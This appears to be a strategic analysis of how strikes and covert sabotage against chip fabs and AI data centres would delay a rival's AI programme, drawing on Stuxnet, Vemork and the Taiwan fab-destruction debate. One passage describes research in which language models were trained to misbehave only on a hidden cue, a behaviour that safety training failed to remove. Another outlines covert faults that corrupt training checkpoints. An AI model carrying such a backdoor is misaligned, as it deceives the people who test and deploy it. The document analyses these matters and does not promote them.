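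Recovery from these accidents took between a few days and about three months, and it depended more on contamination and lost power than on how much burned. Deliberate destruction would almost certainly take much longer to repair. Each accident affected at most part of a country's industry, so suppliers elsewhere could send people and parts. After an attack on several fabs, the owners would compete for the same machines and specialists. The fabs in Naka and Austin also made older kinds of chip, whose equipment is easier to replace. An attacker can also attack again, as Iran did in Bahrain, or cut off the electricity and shipping that an undamaged fab needs.

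The Gulf war also caused a milder disruption, to the supply of helium, which fabs use for cooling. Before the war, Qatar supplied roughly 30% of the world's helium, most of it by sea through the Strait of Hormuz. When Iran closed the strait, chipmakers in East Asia, particularly in South Korea, risked running short. Output at TSMC, the largest of them, shows no sign of serious harm. TrendForce found that it shipped more wafers in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. Shortages may still have raised costs or hurt smaller firms. But chipmakers hold stocks, recycle some of the gas and can buy it from the United States, and industries in past wars often coped in similar ways when they lost a single input.

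### The proposal that Taiwan destroy its own fabs

The best-known plan for destroying fabs was meant to prevent a war over Taiwan, not to slow anyone's AI. In *Broken Nest*, the political scientists McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. They thought China could probably conquer the island even if the United States intervened, so deterrence by denial was losing its credibility. They also considered it reckless to threaten a war between nuclear powers, which left deterrence by punishment. China made only 6% of the semiconductors it used in 2020, so they expected the loss of TSMC to immobilise China's high-tech industries during the war and seriously harm the country for years afterwards.

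The threat would work only if China believed that Taiwan would wreck its own most valuable industry. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would act once Taiwan had confirmed an invasion, and they wanted the United States and its allies to prepare refuge for TSMC's engineers. They cited the precedent of Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron mines to deter Nazi Germany. They thought the threat would need to be combined with other measures, including sanctions, preparations for guerrilla war and an assurance from Washington that it would not support Taiwanese independence.

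Taiwan's government rejected the idea. In October 2022 Bloomberg reported that the White House had a contingency plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants. Taiwan News carried a denial from Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, who also thought destroying the plants was pointless because TSMC relies on foreign parts and equipment. Gizmodo quotes him comparing the company to a golden hen that would lay no golden eggs for China. By May 2023 Taiwan was saying it would defend the fabs against the Americans if necessary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing*.

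By then Chinese propagandists had used the proposal to spread fear in Taiwan, a campaign traced in SOAS China Institute's *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (2023). In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (2024), a reply to his critics, McKinney complains that the campaign accused the United States of intending to blow up TSMC and almost always left out the invasion that would come first.

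Some influential Americans favoured destroying TSMC's factories rather than letting China capture them. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched", according to DatacenterDynamics' *Trump's Undersecretary of Defense for Policy*. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations disagreed in *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* (2023). He argued that China wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry and would want it just as much without one. He also thought the threat would weaken Taiwanese people's trust in the United States and their will to resist. He believed the United States could disable captured factories without force by refusing to supply machines and maintenance.

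McKinney doubts that refusing to supply the fabs would be enough. He expects Chinese engineers would eventually find a workable solution, as they did with an older generation of lithography, and he thinks anyone who relies on the fabs failing by themselves is almost inviting China to take them. Both men may be right, over different periods. If an AI race lasts only a few years, a captured fab that stands idle for three of them is worth little more to China than a destroyed one, and the United States loses the fab's chips either way.

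The other main dispute is about cost. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected in 2023 that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney answered that an invasion would already have done enormous economic damage, and that her objection makes sense only if the United States would go on buying chips from occupied Taiwan. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate the same year that a halt in TSMC's production would cost between $600 billion and more than $1 trillion a year for the first several years.

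A war would cost far more than these sums, which weakens the case for the threat as a deterrent. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, including the effect of the lost chips. Eric Chan of the US Air Force argued against McKinney and Harris that a government willing to bear the cost of the war would not be deterred by also losing some fabs. Roger Cliff, a China specialist at the US Army War College, largely agreed in a podcast about the proposal. In *Broken Nest*, Cliff (2022) pointed out that China would also risk more than $600 billion a year in exports to the United States and Japan. He still thought the threat might add a little to deterrence, but nobody can calculate how much Chinese leaders would sacrifice for unification, because its value to them is mostly symbolic.

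### Switching the machines off

Taiwan may not need explosives to carry out such a threat. Unnamed Bloomberg sources quoted in the Bangkok Post said in 2024 that ASML can shut down its EUV machines remotely and had reassured the Dutch government that it could do so. They also said the machines need so much upkeep that they soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. McKinney writes that the Dutch government has practised the remote shutdown, but the Bangkok Post report mentions only invasion simulations that it ran to assess the risks.

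A remote shutdown would be quicker than demolition, and it might be reversible if the invasion failed, so Taiwan would have less to lose by using it. McKinney prefers it for that speed, its lower risk of accidents and the involvement of a third party, which he thinks makes the threat more credible. But he warns that the command might not get through if China had first cut Taiwan's communications. And if ASML could reverse the shutdown, Chinese engineers might eventually be able to as well, which would make it less of a deterrent than a ruined fab.

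### Who would lose most

The loss of TSMC would slow American AI first, because American companies buy most of the AI chips it makes. Ferguson therefore finds the old threats against the fabs unconvincing if those fabs give the United States eleven times as much computing power as China. The AI company Anthropic forecast that ratio on the condition that Washington tightens its export controls. The shares of computing power that Pilz and colleagues found in early 2025 imply a lead of about five to one. The lead is large on either figure, and much of it depends on TSMC.

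How credible the threats are depends on how China takes control. After an invasion, the fabs would probably stop supplying the United States anyway, so it would lose little more if they were destroyed. Ferguson describes a less violent route, in which China asserts a right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's trade and dares Washington to resist. The fabs would then keep running and American companies might keep receiving chips, so destroying them would mean giving up a supply that still existed.

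China would also lose the ordinary chips that TSMC makes for its phones, computers and cars, and before long the supply of newly made Nvidia chips to smuggle. Huawei has also relied partly on TSMC for its AI chips, obtaining a large number of processors through intermediaries before TSMC stopped the deliveries in 2024. But SMIC's fabs would still be working, and would make a larger share of the world's new AI chips than before. The United States would keep its lead in installed chips, but its lead in new ones would depend on how quickly TSMC's Arizona fabs, Intel and Samsung could expand.

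American export controls reduce what China would lose. McKinney observes that the more chips the United States withholds in peacetime, the more China learns to do without them, and the smaller the shock if a war cuts off the rest. He adds that if the controls work and China cannot make good substitutes, it has more reason to take TSMC by force.

An attacker who wanted to slow Chinese AI would do more damage by striking SMIC. Chinese companies would then have to get much of their AI hardware from stockpiles and smuggling. McKinney and Harris thought Taiwan should publicise plans to hit chip plants on the mainland with missiles, as a further deterrent to invasion. But any attacker would be bombing the territory of a nuclear power, and China could answer by attacking TSMC.

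## Covert sabotage

A government that wants to slow a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme without bombing its territory can try covert sabotage. Strategists generally expect states to try this before firing any missiles, as an early step in escalation.

### What saboteurs could aim at

A saboteur could spoil a training run, making the model worse or forcing the developer to start again. Damage to chips or cooling would reduce the rival's available compute, as it did in the Gulf, but might be mistaken for ordinary failure. Fabs always produce some defective chips, so a small rise in defects could deprive a rival of thousands of accelerators before anyone looked for a saboteur. A saboteur could also tamper with a finished model, or merely lead its owner to suspect tampering.

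Cutting the power usually has a shorter effect, unless it also breaks something that is hard to replace. A blackout hit Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in April 2021. *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, reports that David Albright, a former weapons inspector, suspected the sudden stop had wrecked centrifuges, which need to slow down gradually. But AI chips normally survive a power cut.

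Sabotage is attractive mainly because it may avoid a war. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) recounts that President George W. Bush wanted a "third option" against Iran's nuclear programme, between air strikes and doing nothing. His successor, Barack Obama, feared that if the covert operation failed, Israel might bomb Iran and start a regional war. Secrecy also lets the victim avoid retaliating, since a government that has not publicly blamed anyone is under less pressure to respond.

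But secrecy limits the damage an attacker can do. Breaking into a computer network can be cheap, but *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) points out that wrecking machinery through a network requires detailed knowledge of the physical process. Engineers often carry that knowledge in their heads, so the attacker needs spies as well as hackers. Once the victim discovers the method, it can fix the same weakness at all its sites, and other states may copy the method.

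In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects sabotage to slow an AI programme but not stop it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference early and go back to a checkpoint from before it began. Malicious code meant to destroy chips would have to spread through several kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and the owners could switch the machines off. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept advancing. Games are weak evidence, though, because they mostly reflect what the players and designers already believe.

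### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly built to attack Iran's Natanz plant, is the best-measured case of covert sabotage because international inspectors were regularly counting the centrifuges it was meant to break. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Iran ran them in groups of 164, called cascades. Their design was old and fragile, and up to 10% could fail in a normal year.

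Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the change from their operators. The attackers wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence, and partly succeeded. Vićić and colleagues describe recriminations, the dismissal of scientists and temporary shutdowns of large blocks of machines.

Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went on hiding the attack (quoted in Schneier 2013, *More on Stuxnet*). *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (Langner 2013) describes an earlier version that was far more complex and stealthier. Within a few years, security researchers had found the simpler version that followed.

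*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. It describes Stuxnet as a reasonable but unproven explanation, since a batch of badly made centrifuges could also have failed. Iran's president admitted only that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

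The inspectors' figures, which Albright and colleagues reproduce, show that the working part of the plant barely grew between August 2009 and November 2010. In August 2009, 28 cascades were enriching uranium. The number fell to 24 by that November and was 23 the following August. In November 2010 the inspectors reported about 1,000 more centrifuges at work than in August, which brought the total to roughly 29 cascades.

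Yet Iran's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were failing, and then stayed at about the new level for many months. The remaining machines must have been producing more uranium each. They still produced far less than their designers had intended, so Iran's output might have risen further without the sabotage.

Stuxnet broke a small share of the centrifuges it could have damaged, but a larger one than MIRI's estimate of 11%. That estimate is right as a share of all the centrifuges installed (1,000 out of a peak of 8,692, or 11.5%), but almost a third of those were in a section that was not yet running, where a change of speed could not have broken them. Of the 5,904 that were probably spinning, 1,000 is about 17%. Iran also disconnected 1,804 machines in the worst-hit section, or 31% of those spinning, though it may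 have disconnected some as a precaution.

### How much time Iran lost

Early estimates held that Stuxnet had set Iran's nuclear programme back by three to five years, but later ones put the delay at months, according to the Cato Institute. Slayton estimates it at less than three months. She also thinks the operation probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, though both sides valued the outcome far above what they spent. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) reports that Albright's institute concluded in February 2011 that Stuxnet had slowed the Natanz plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

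In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) argues that the evidence of damage is circumstantial and that the 2009 version of Stuxnet may even have benefited Iran on balance. An attack that does little harm can still show the victim where its defences are weak.

Langner estimates a much longer delay, of over two years. Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program* reports his view that the attackers wanted to shorten the life of the centrifuges and make the control systems seem beyond the Iranians' understanding, rather than destroy the plant. He argues that breaking every centrifuge at once would have caused less delay, because Iran could mass-produce them and had a large stock.

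Albright's institute disagreed about the stock. It thought Iran might have enough material for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total, according to Iran Times. Iran had about 9,000 installed and had lost perhaps 2,000 to ordinary breakage and Stuxnet, which would have left enough material for another 1,000 to 4,000. If so, destroying all 9,000 would have crippled the programme for far longer than gradual wear did. Similarly, an AI rival that can easily replace its chips may lose more time to a fault it doesn't understand, while one under export controls probably loses more when its chips are destroyed.

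The lower estimates of the delay have better support. The inspectors measured Iran's output and found that it rose, whereas Langner has to estimate what a healthy plant would have produced. He also acknowledges that Stuxnet's impact is unclear, because nobody outside knows how many of the plant's controllers it infected. But the plant did not grow for fifteen months, so an estimate of a few weeks is probably too low, at least for the delay to its expansion.

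### The heavy-water plant at Vemork

During the Second World War, the Allies attacked the supply of heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. Only one plant, at Vemork in Norway, made it in quantity. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow down neutrons, and only heavy water, very pure graphite and beryllium are practical. German physicists tested graphite, but their sample was impure and they wrongly rejected it. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham, 1998), this made Norway's heavy water strategically important.

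The first covert operation removed the plant's heavy water without doing any damage. In March 1940 a French intelligence officer persuaded the plant's owners to hand over their 185 kilograms, then the world's entire stock. He booked himself and his cargo on two flights, one to Scotland and one to Amsterdam, and took the one to Scotland. German aircraft forced the Amsterdam flight to land in Hamburg, where it was searched.

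Germany occupied Norway a month later and expanded production. In November 1942 Britain sent soldiers in gliders to destroy the plant, but the gliders crashed and 41 men died in the crashes or were killed by the Germans. The following February a small team of Norwegian commandos broke in, blew up the equipment and about 500 kilograms of heavy water, and escaped without losing anyone. The plant was producing again within months.

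In November 1943 more than 140 American bombers attacked the plant at Vemork. They killed about twenty Norwegian civilians and missed most of the heavy-water equipment, which was in a basement. The bombing did less physical damage than an earlier commando raid, but it persuaded the Germans to give up production there and move the remaining heavy water to Germany. In February 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian civilians.

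The loss of heavy water may well have kept Germany from building a working reactor. The last German experiment, in 1945, used 1.5 tons of heavy water and failed to sustain a chain reaction. Physicists in Cambridge had estimated in 1941 that a reactor would need three to six tons. Germany lost roughly one ton in the commando raid and the ferry sinking, and more when production ended. After the war, Kurt Diebner, who led one of the German research groups, blamed the lack of Norwegian heavy water. But Germany was short of uranium too. According to the physicist Cameron Reed's *Piles of piles* (2020), an American heavy-water reactor contained 2.8 tons of uranium, almost twice as much as the German experiment.

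The attacks probably had little effect on Germany's progress towards a bomb. The historian Mark Walker has shown that the German authorities decided in 1942, before any raid had succeeded, not to attempt an industrial-scale bomb project. Even with a working reactor in 1945, Germany would have been years from a weapon.

Vemork was also an unusually good target, because Germany had no other large source of heavy water and mistakenly believed that nothing could replace it. An AI programme with chips in many data centres does not depend on any one of them in this way. Its supply of new chips may be more like Germany's supply of heavy water, especially in China, which depends heavily on SMIC.

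### Would hidden faults work better than explosions?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that hackers could quietly degrade a rival's training so that the finished model performs poorly. The best argument for this method is that a hidden fault may be present in every checkpoint saved since the fault began, whereas an explosion leaves copies in other cities intact.

Suppose a fault begins at the end of day 10 of a 100-day training run, and the developer discovers it at the end of day 60. The developer would lose 50 days of computation by returning to the last clean checkpoint. It would lose only one day if a missile destroyed the site but a day-old copy survived elsewhere. If the developer can't tell when the fault began, it may have to start again and lose all 60 days. But it still has its chips, and can resume at full speed as soon as it has removed the fault. After an explosion, a developer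 with no spare cluster might wait four months or more for a new site. The more spare compute a rival has, therefore, the more harm a hidden fault does relative to an explosion.

The fault also has to go unnoticed for a long time. A fault large enough to ruin a model would usually show up in the developer's measurements, and one too small to notice may not matter much. A fault between these sizes could probably do some damage before it was traced, because large training runs often go wrong by accident and engineers can spend weeks looking for the cause. But a rival whose model ended up 5% less capable than planned could still compete.

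A run of unexplained failures might also persuade a government to give up. Vićić and colleagues model this idea for a state that faces sanctions over a risky project. The state doesn't know the project's true chance of success and has to judge it from results, which a hidden attack makes look worse. Let S be the cost of the sanctions and V the value of success. Without hidden attacks, the state abandons any project whose chance of success is below S/V. If the attack divides the apparent chance by 1 + γ, and the state puts the probability that no attack is taking place at p, it abandons projects whose true chance is below

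(S/V) ÷ (p/(1 + γ) + 1 − p).

If the harm from sanctions equals a fifth of the value of success, the state normally gives up when the chance of success is below 20%. If an attack halves the apparent chance and the state thinks it 80% likely that nobody is attacking, it gives up projects with a true chance of up to 33%. But if it thinks an attack is 80% likely, the threshold falls to 22%, and the attack achieves almost nothing. The formula slightly overstates the attack's effect, because it leaves out the suspicion that bad results themselves arouse. If all chances of success were equally likely beforehand, allowing for that suspicion lowers the 33% to 30%.

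Sabotage meant to convince a rival that its programme is hopeless is unlikely to work between the United States and China, whose governments already suspect each other of hacking. If a Chinese laboratory's model disappointed, the laboratory would see American models built by similar methods doing well, so it would have more reason to look for a fault than to conclude that the project was hopeless. Iran had less to compare its nuclear programme with, and it kept enriching uranium despite the sabotage.

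### Doubt about a finished model

Even after a rival has its model, a general who thinks an enemy may have tampered with it might refuse to let it control weapons or plan operations, whether or not anyone has touched it. Tests can't fully reassure him. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Someone who doesn't know the cue could test such a model for a long time without seeing anything wrong.

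The argument is plausible for uses in which one failure could be disastrous, such as nuclear command, but much weaker for the uses that matter most in a race towards superintelligence. Researchers can check a suspect model's code and rerun its experiments, so they could keep using it to develop the next model. The military could also have a new model trained under closer guard, or use the old one anyway if it feared losing a war without it. A careful military would worry about tampering even if no enemy had tried it, so an actual attack may add little to its doubts.

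Creating doubt also conflicts with hiding a fault. A rival that suspects sabotage will trust its finished model less, but it will also be quicker to blame its failures on an enemy and keep going. An attacker could try both in turn, first hiding the attack and later letting the victim find out. Langner thinks something similar happened with Stuxnet. Although exposure ended the operation, he suggests that the attackers eventually saw some benefit in it, because it showed the world what they could do.

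### How exposed American AI sites are

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the best-known public assessment of American AI sites, describes them as badly exposed to both theft and sabotage. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists and visited data centres with former special-forces soldiers. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI laboratories. They also worry about insiders and about data-centre parts made in China, which could arrive already compromised.

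According to a report covered in Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The published version of the report leaves out the method. China could also prolong the outage by delaying replacement parts, many of which have waiting lists of several years.

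National security professionals described to Harris and Harris how China might combine theft with sabotage. It would wait until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, and then disrupt the laboratory's work in deniable ways while Chinese companies finished building superintelligence themselves. Theft would make the sabotage much more valuable, because a state that has just stolen its rival's model could overtake that rival during even a short delay.

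Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the details are secret and the sources anonymous. The authors also sell advice on the problem they describe. They told Perrigo of two attacks on AI data centres. One succeeded in stealing intellectual property, while the other failed to take out a component whose loss would have shut the site for months. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, agreed that American AI companies are poorly matched against China's intelligence services, but his examples were of theft. The public evidence for successful espionage is therefore much stronger than the evidence for successful sabotage.

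The assessment dates from April 2025, and security may have changed since. OpenAI said at the time that the claims about its weaknesses appeared outdated, and Harris and Harris acknowledged that most leading laboratories had improved somewhat. But they thought sites still under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were likely to have the same weaknesses, and owners could not easily add the necessary protection later.

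Harris and Harris studied only American sites, so their findings are weak evidence of how well an American operation would work in China. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list the effectiveness of sabotage as an open research question. They think opportunities for sabotage are probably good now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

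## How much delay lost compute causes

A rival that loses 90% of its compute to sabotage or missiles can fall behind by anywhere from a month to several years, depending mostly on how many new chips it receives afterwards. Both ends of that range come from simple arithmetic.

### If new chips keep arriving

Suppose a country's stock of compute grows by a factor g every year. An attack destroys a fraction f of the stock, but the chips that the country was already due to receive still arrive on schedule. Count today's stock as 1. After t years the country would have had gᵗ. After the attack it has gᵗ − f, because it is missing the destroyed chips and nothing else. If a project needs m times today's stock, the attack delays it by

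ln((m + f)/m) ÷ ln g years.

If g = 3, a round number chosen for illustration, and an attack destroys 90% of the stock, the country needs 7 months to get back to where it was (m = 1). A project that needs ten times the pre-attack stock is delayed by only one month, from 25 months to 26, because by then the country has so many newer chips that the old ones hardly matter.

Computing power has lately grown more slowly than threefold a year. *Data Insights*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that newly sold AI computing power has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and that compute capacity grew 2.6 times over the latest year. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 includes the 2023 boom, when the institute estimates that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. If growth is 2.5 times a year, every delay is a fifth longer than if it is threefold.

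| What happens after the attack | 50% destroyed, g = 2.5 | 90% destroyed, g = 2.5 | 90% destroyed, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips arrive on schedule: delay in regaining today's stock | 5 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| New chips arrive on schedule: delay in reaching ten times today's stock | under 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| All later deliveries shrink by the same fraction: delay in reaching any target | 9 months | 30 months | 25 months |

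The leading developers' compute is growing faster than the world's, which shortens the delay for them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips.

### If the loss carries over to later chips

The bottom row of the table describes a country whose new chips do not arrive on schedule. Companies pay for new chips partly with what the old ones earn, so a company that has lost its data centres may have to cancel its orders. If every later delivery shrinks in the same proportion as the stock, the country follows its old growth curve from a lower starting point, and the delay is

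−ln(1 − f) ÷ ln g years,

whatever the target. For a 90% loss that comes to 2.1 years with g = 3 and 2.5 years with g = 2.5. An attacker who destroyed 90% of the stock and then 90% of every new delivery would cause exactly the same delay.

One company could easily end up in this position. A whole country is less likely to, because chips that a bankrupt company cannot pay for will go to another buyer or to the government. If its suppliers are unharmed, a rich country's delay after a single attack is probably closer to those in the upper rows of the table.

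Destroying chip factories causes far more delay than destroying data centres. If chip production stops for T years and then resumes where it left off, every later delivery is pushed back by T years, which adds T years to the delay. Even one new fab takes two to four years to build in peacetime, so if a strike that destroys 90% of data-centre compute delays a tenfold expansion by a month, destroying the fabs as well would delay it by at least two years.

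This assumes that the industry resumes at its old size. If production instead resumed at the level it would have reached without the attack, a two-year stop combined with the 90% strike would delay the tenfold target by only 6 months. But factories that had been out of action for two years would then have to make about six times as many chips as before, so the longer delay is much more plausible.

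### How far better algorithms make up for lost chips

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts recent algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, so each year a developer needs 3.5 times less computation to get the same result. If algorithms kept improving at that rate after an attack, effective compute would grow almost ninefold a year (2.5 × 3.5). A lasting 90% loss of chips would then cause a delay of 13 months instead of 30.

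Algorithms would probably improve more slowly, because researchers find better ones by running experiments, which need chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats experimental compute as the source of algorithmic progress. If the growth rate of compute halves there, so does the growth rate of the "time horizon", the length of software task that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. In a model of this kind, a lasting 90% loss of chips eventually delays algorithms by the same 30 months as hardware, so algorithmic progress no longer shortens the overall delay. This effect builds gradually, because methods that researchers found before the attack survive it. The delay from a lasting loss should therefore be between 13 and 30 months. This roughly matches the rule of thumb in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that a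 tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years.

A developer short of chips might also try harder to use them efficiently. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argues in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that companies unable to build data centres would put the money and talent into algorithms. It cites an estimate that training GPT-2, an early language model, once cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent now costs $73. But part of that saving came from cheaper and faster chips. Researchers also made the improvements while their compute for experiments was growing every year, so the estimate is weak evidence of what they could do with a tenth of their chips.

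A finished AI model works as well after an attack as before, but the arithmetic so far also assumes that a rival's capability rises and falls with its stock of chips. One calculation accounts for this by modifying a model of AI research from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It treats a developer's capability as the total of all the training the developer has ever done, weighted by the efficiency of the algorithms used at the time. Losing chips therefore slows further progress but does not reduce that total.

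The calculation compares two developers at the same level, neither of which receives any new chips. One keeps all its research chips and the other has a tenth as many for experiments, for automated researchers and for training. The smaller one takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown N follows from

N = (q × k^β)^(1/(1 + β)),

where k is the cut in compute (here 10), q is the factor by which research effort falls, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. With q = 4 and β = 1, for example, N is about 6.3. It is less than ten because the smaller developer, having taken longer, reaches each milestone with better algorithms than its rival had there, and so needs less computation.

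Gan (2026) reaches a lower figure in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's study of how long the United States and China could sustain a pause in AI development. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so a developer that lost 90% of its compute would still move at 32% of its old speed, or about three times more slowly. He chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario, not as estimates. The figure of six is not firmly measured either. Its range mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast algorithms are improving today, and it depends partly on a poll of AI researchers about how much experiments matter.

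### Handing the surviving chips to one project

An attacker usually cares more about a country's leading AI project than about its total compute, and the government can protect that project by centralising the surviving chips. If the project had 25% of national compute before an attack that destroyed 90%, and the government then gives it 90% of what is left, the project has 9% of the country's original compute. That is 36% of what the project had before, compared with 10% for the country as a whole. If the loss carries over to all later chips, centralisation cuts the delay from 30 months to 13, before counting any help from algorithms.

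On these figures, an attack that destroys less than 72% of national compute leaves the leading project with more chips than it had before. Even if the attack destroys 90%, the project catches up with where it would have been without the attack after about three months and is ahead from then on, provided new chips arrive on schedule and it gets 90% of those as well.

A starting share of 25% may be too high. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and it estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI also estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's figure is from about the same date, and the United States has three quarters of world compute, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers*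 found, OpenAI had about 10% of American compute. After a 90% national loss, a project that started with 10% and received 90% of the remaining compute would have 9% of the original total, nearly as much as before.

To replace lost compute, the American government would need to negotiate with only a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Leading developers already rent part of that, but much of the rest runs advertising, search and other companies' software.

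It is less clear whether the project could use all these chips. Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's own designs provide most of the rest. A developer would need time to adapt its software to chips it has never used. Many of the chips would be in other companies' buildings, and a training run spread over many sites may be less efficient. The project could gain some research compute more quickly by turning away its own customers. If 37% of its chips had been answering users' questions and all of them were moved to research, its research compute would fall from about 16 units to 9 in the 90% attack, leaving it with 57%. It would also lose the income from those customers and need funding from somebody else.

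A country can offset lost compute by moving what remains to a single project, but only if it has not already centralised. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that China will pool its chips even without an attack, in clusters of more than 100,000, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can come close to matching the Americans. If a country has already given 90% of its compute to one project, it has little left to transfer after an attack, so losing 90% of the country's compute would cut the project's compute by about 90%. China may therefore be less able than the United States to absorb an attack in this way, because it has more need to centralise beforehand.

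### A model of strikes on the United States and China

The most detailed public attempt to combine these factors is a 2026 computer model that estimates how long strikes on compute would delay superintelligence in each country. Its target is the effective compute of the training run that the attacker wants to prevent. One target corresponds to an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and a higher one to superintelligence. A forecast by Romeo Dean supplies the growth of the world's compute, and Epoch AI's data on large clusters supply the American share and its distribution among sites. The AI Futures Project's model then calculates how quickly algorithms improve with a given amount of compute. For each attack, the program calculates a new path for the country's compute and how much later the country reaches the target.

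China starts with about 14% of the world's compute, based on estimates by Zakaria and Corvino. Its share falls to 9% by the date of the strike because the author expects Washington to have cut off some of its imports, smuggling and remote access. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two ways to estimate China's compute. One is to count every chip China has obtained, and the other, which Corvino uses, is to work back from what its AI models need. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's at the end of 2025, so China's share may already be around 9%.

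The model has three levels of attack. In the mildest, the attacker hits either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain, but not both. Destroying between 50% and 90% of existing compute has very little effect on the date of superintelligence, because new chips soon far exceed the loss. Attacking the fabs and packaging plants gives a maximum delay nearly ten times as long. The author assumes that this would remove more than 90% of new compute for years, even if the makers of memory chips and lithography machines were not hit. But the delay shrinks steadily as the country installs more of the chips it needs.

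The medium attack combines attacks on data centres and the chip supply chain. Its maximum delay is not much longer than that of an attack on the supply chain alone, but it stays effective until a later date, because a country that has lost most of its installed chips again depends on the factories to replace them.

In the heaviest attack, the attacker destroys 90% of the country's compute and then 90% of whatever it adds each month, indefinitely. If the loss of the fabs also cut chip production by 90%, only 1% of the planned additions would survive. With g = 2.5, the formulas then give a delay of about five years for as long as the fabs stay out of action.

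The author concludes that an attacker should expect to gain roughly one to five years, and no more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. In a later comment, the author estimated that an attack that cut the leading laboratory's present and future compute by 90% and also hit the supply chain would gain about 7.5 years if it came early, but six months if it came shortly before the final training run would have ended. In every case that gains years, the attacker would have to destroy several dozen targets, and a single target may contain several halls that have to be hit separately.

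Centralising compute nearly cancels the delay from the medium attack. In the model, the government takes nine tenths of the surviving compute, and of any built later, and gives it to the leading company, which stops serving customers. If the attack hits only the supply chain, the victim's leading project can end up better off than it would have been without the attack. The example given is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens Washington into giving one American laboratory more compute than it would otherwise have had.

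### Would the victim really keep building?

These results apply to a government determined to keep racing despite the attack. The author acknowledges that private investors and insurers would probably be unwilling to back data centres that an enemy had shown it would bomb, and assumes that public money would replace theirs. AI companies and their suppliers already spend close to $1 trillion a year on construction and equipment, according to Epoch AI, about as much as the United States spends on its armed forces. A government that believed its survival depended on AI could afford this, since governments have afforded far more in major wars. It might still need a year to pass the laws and sign the contracts, and a year without new construction adds a year to the delay, just as an idle fab does.

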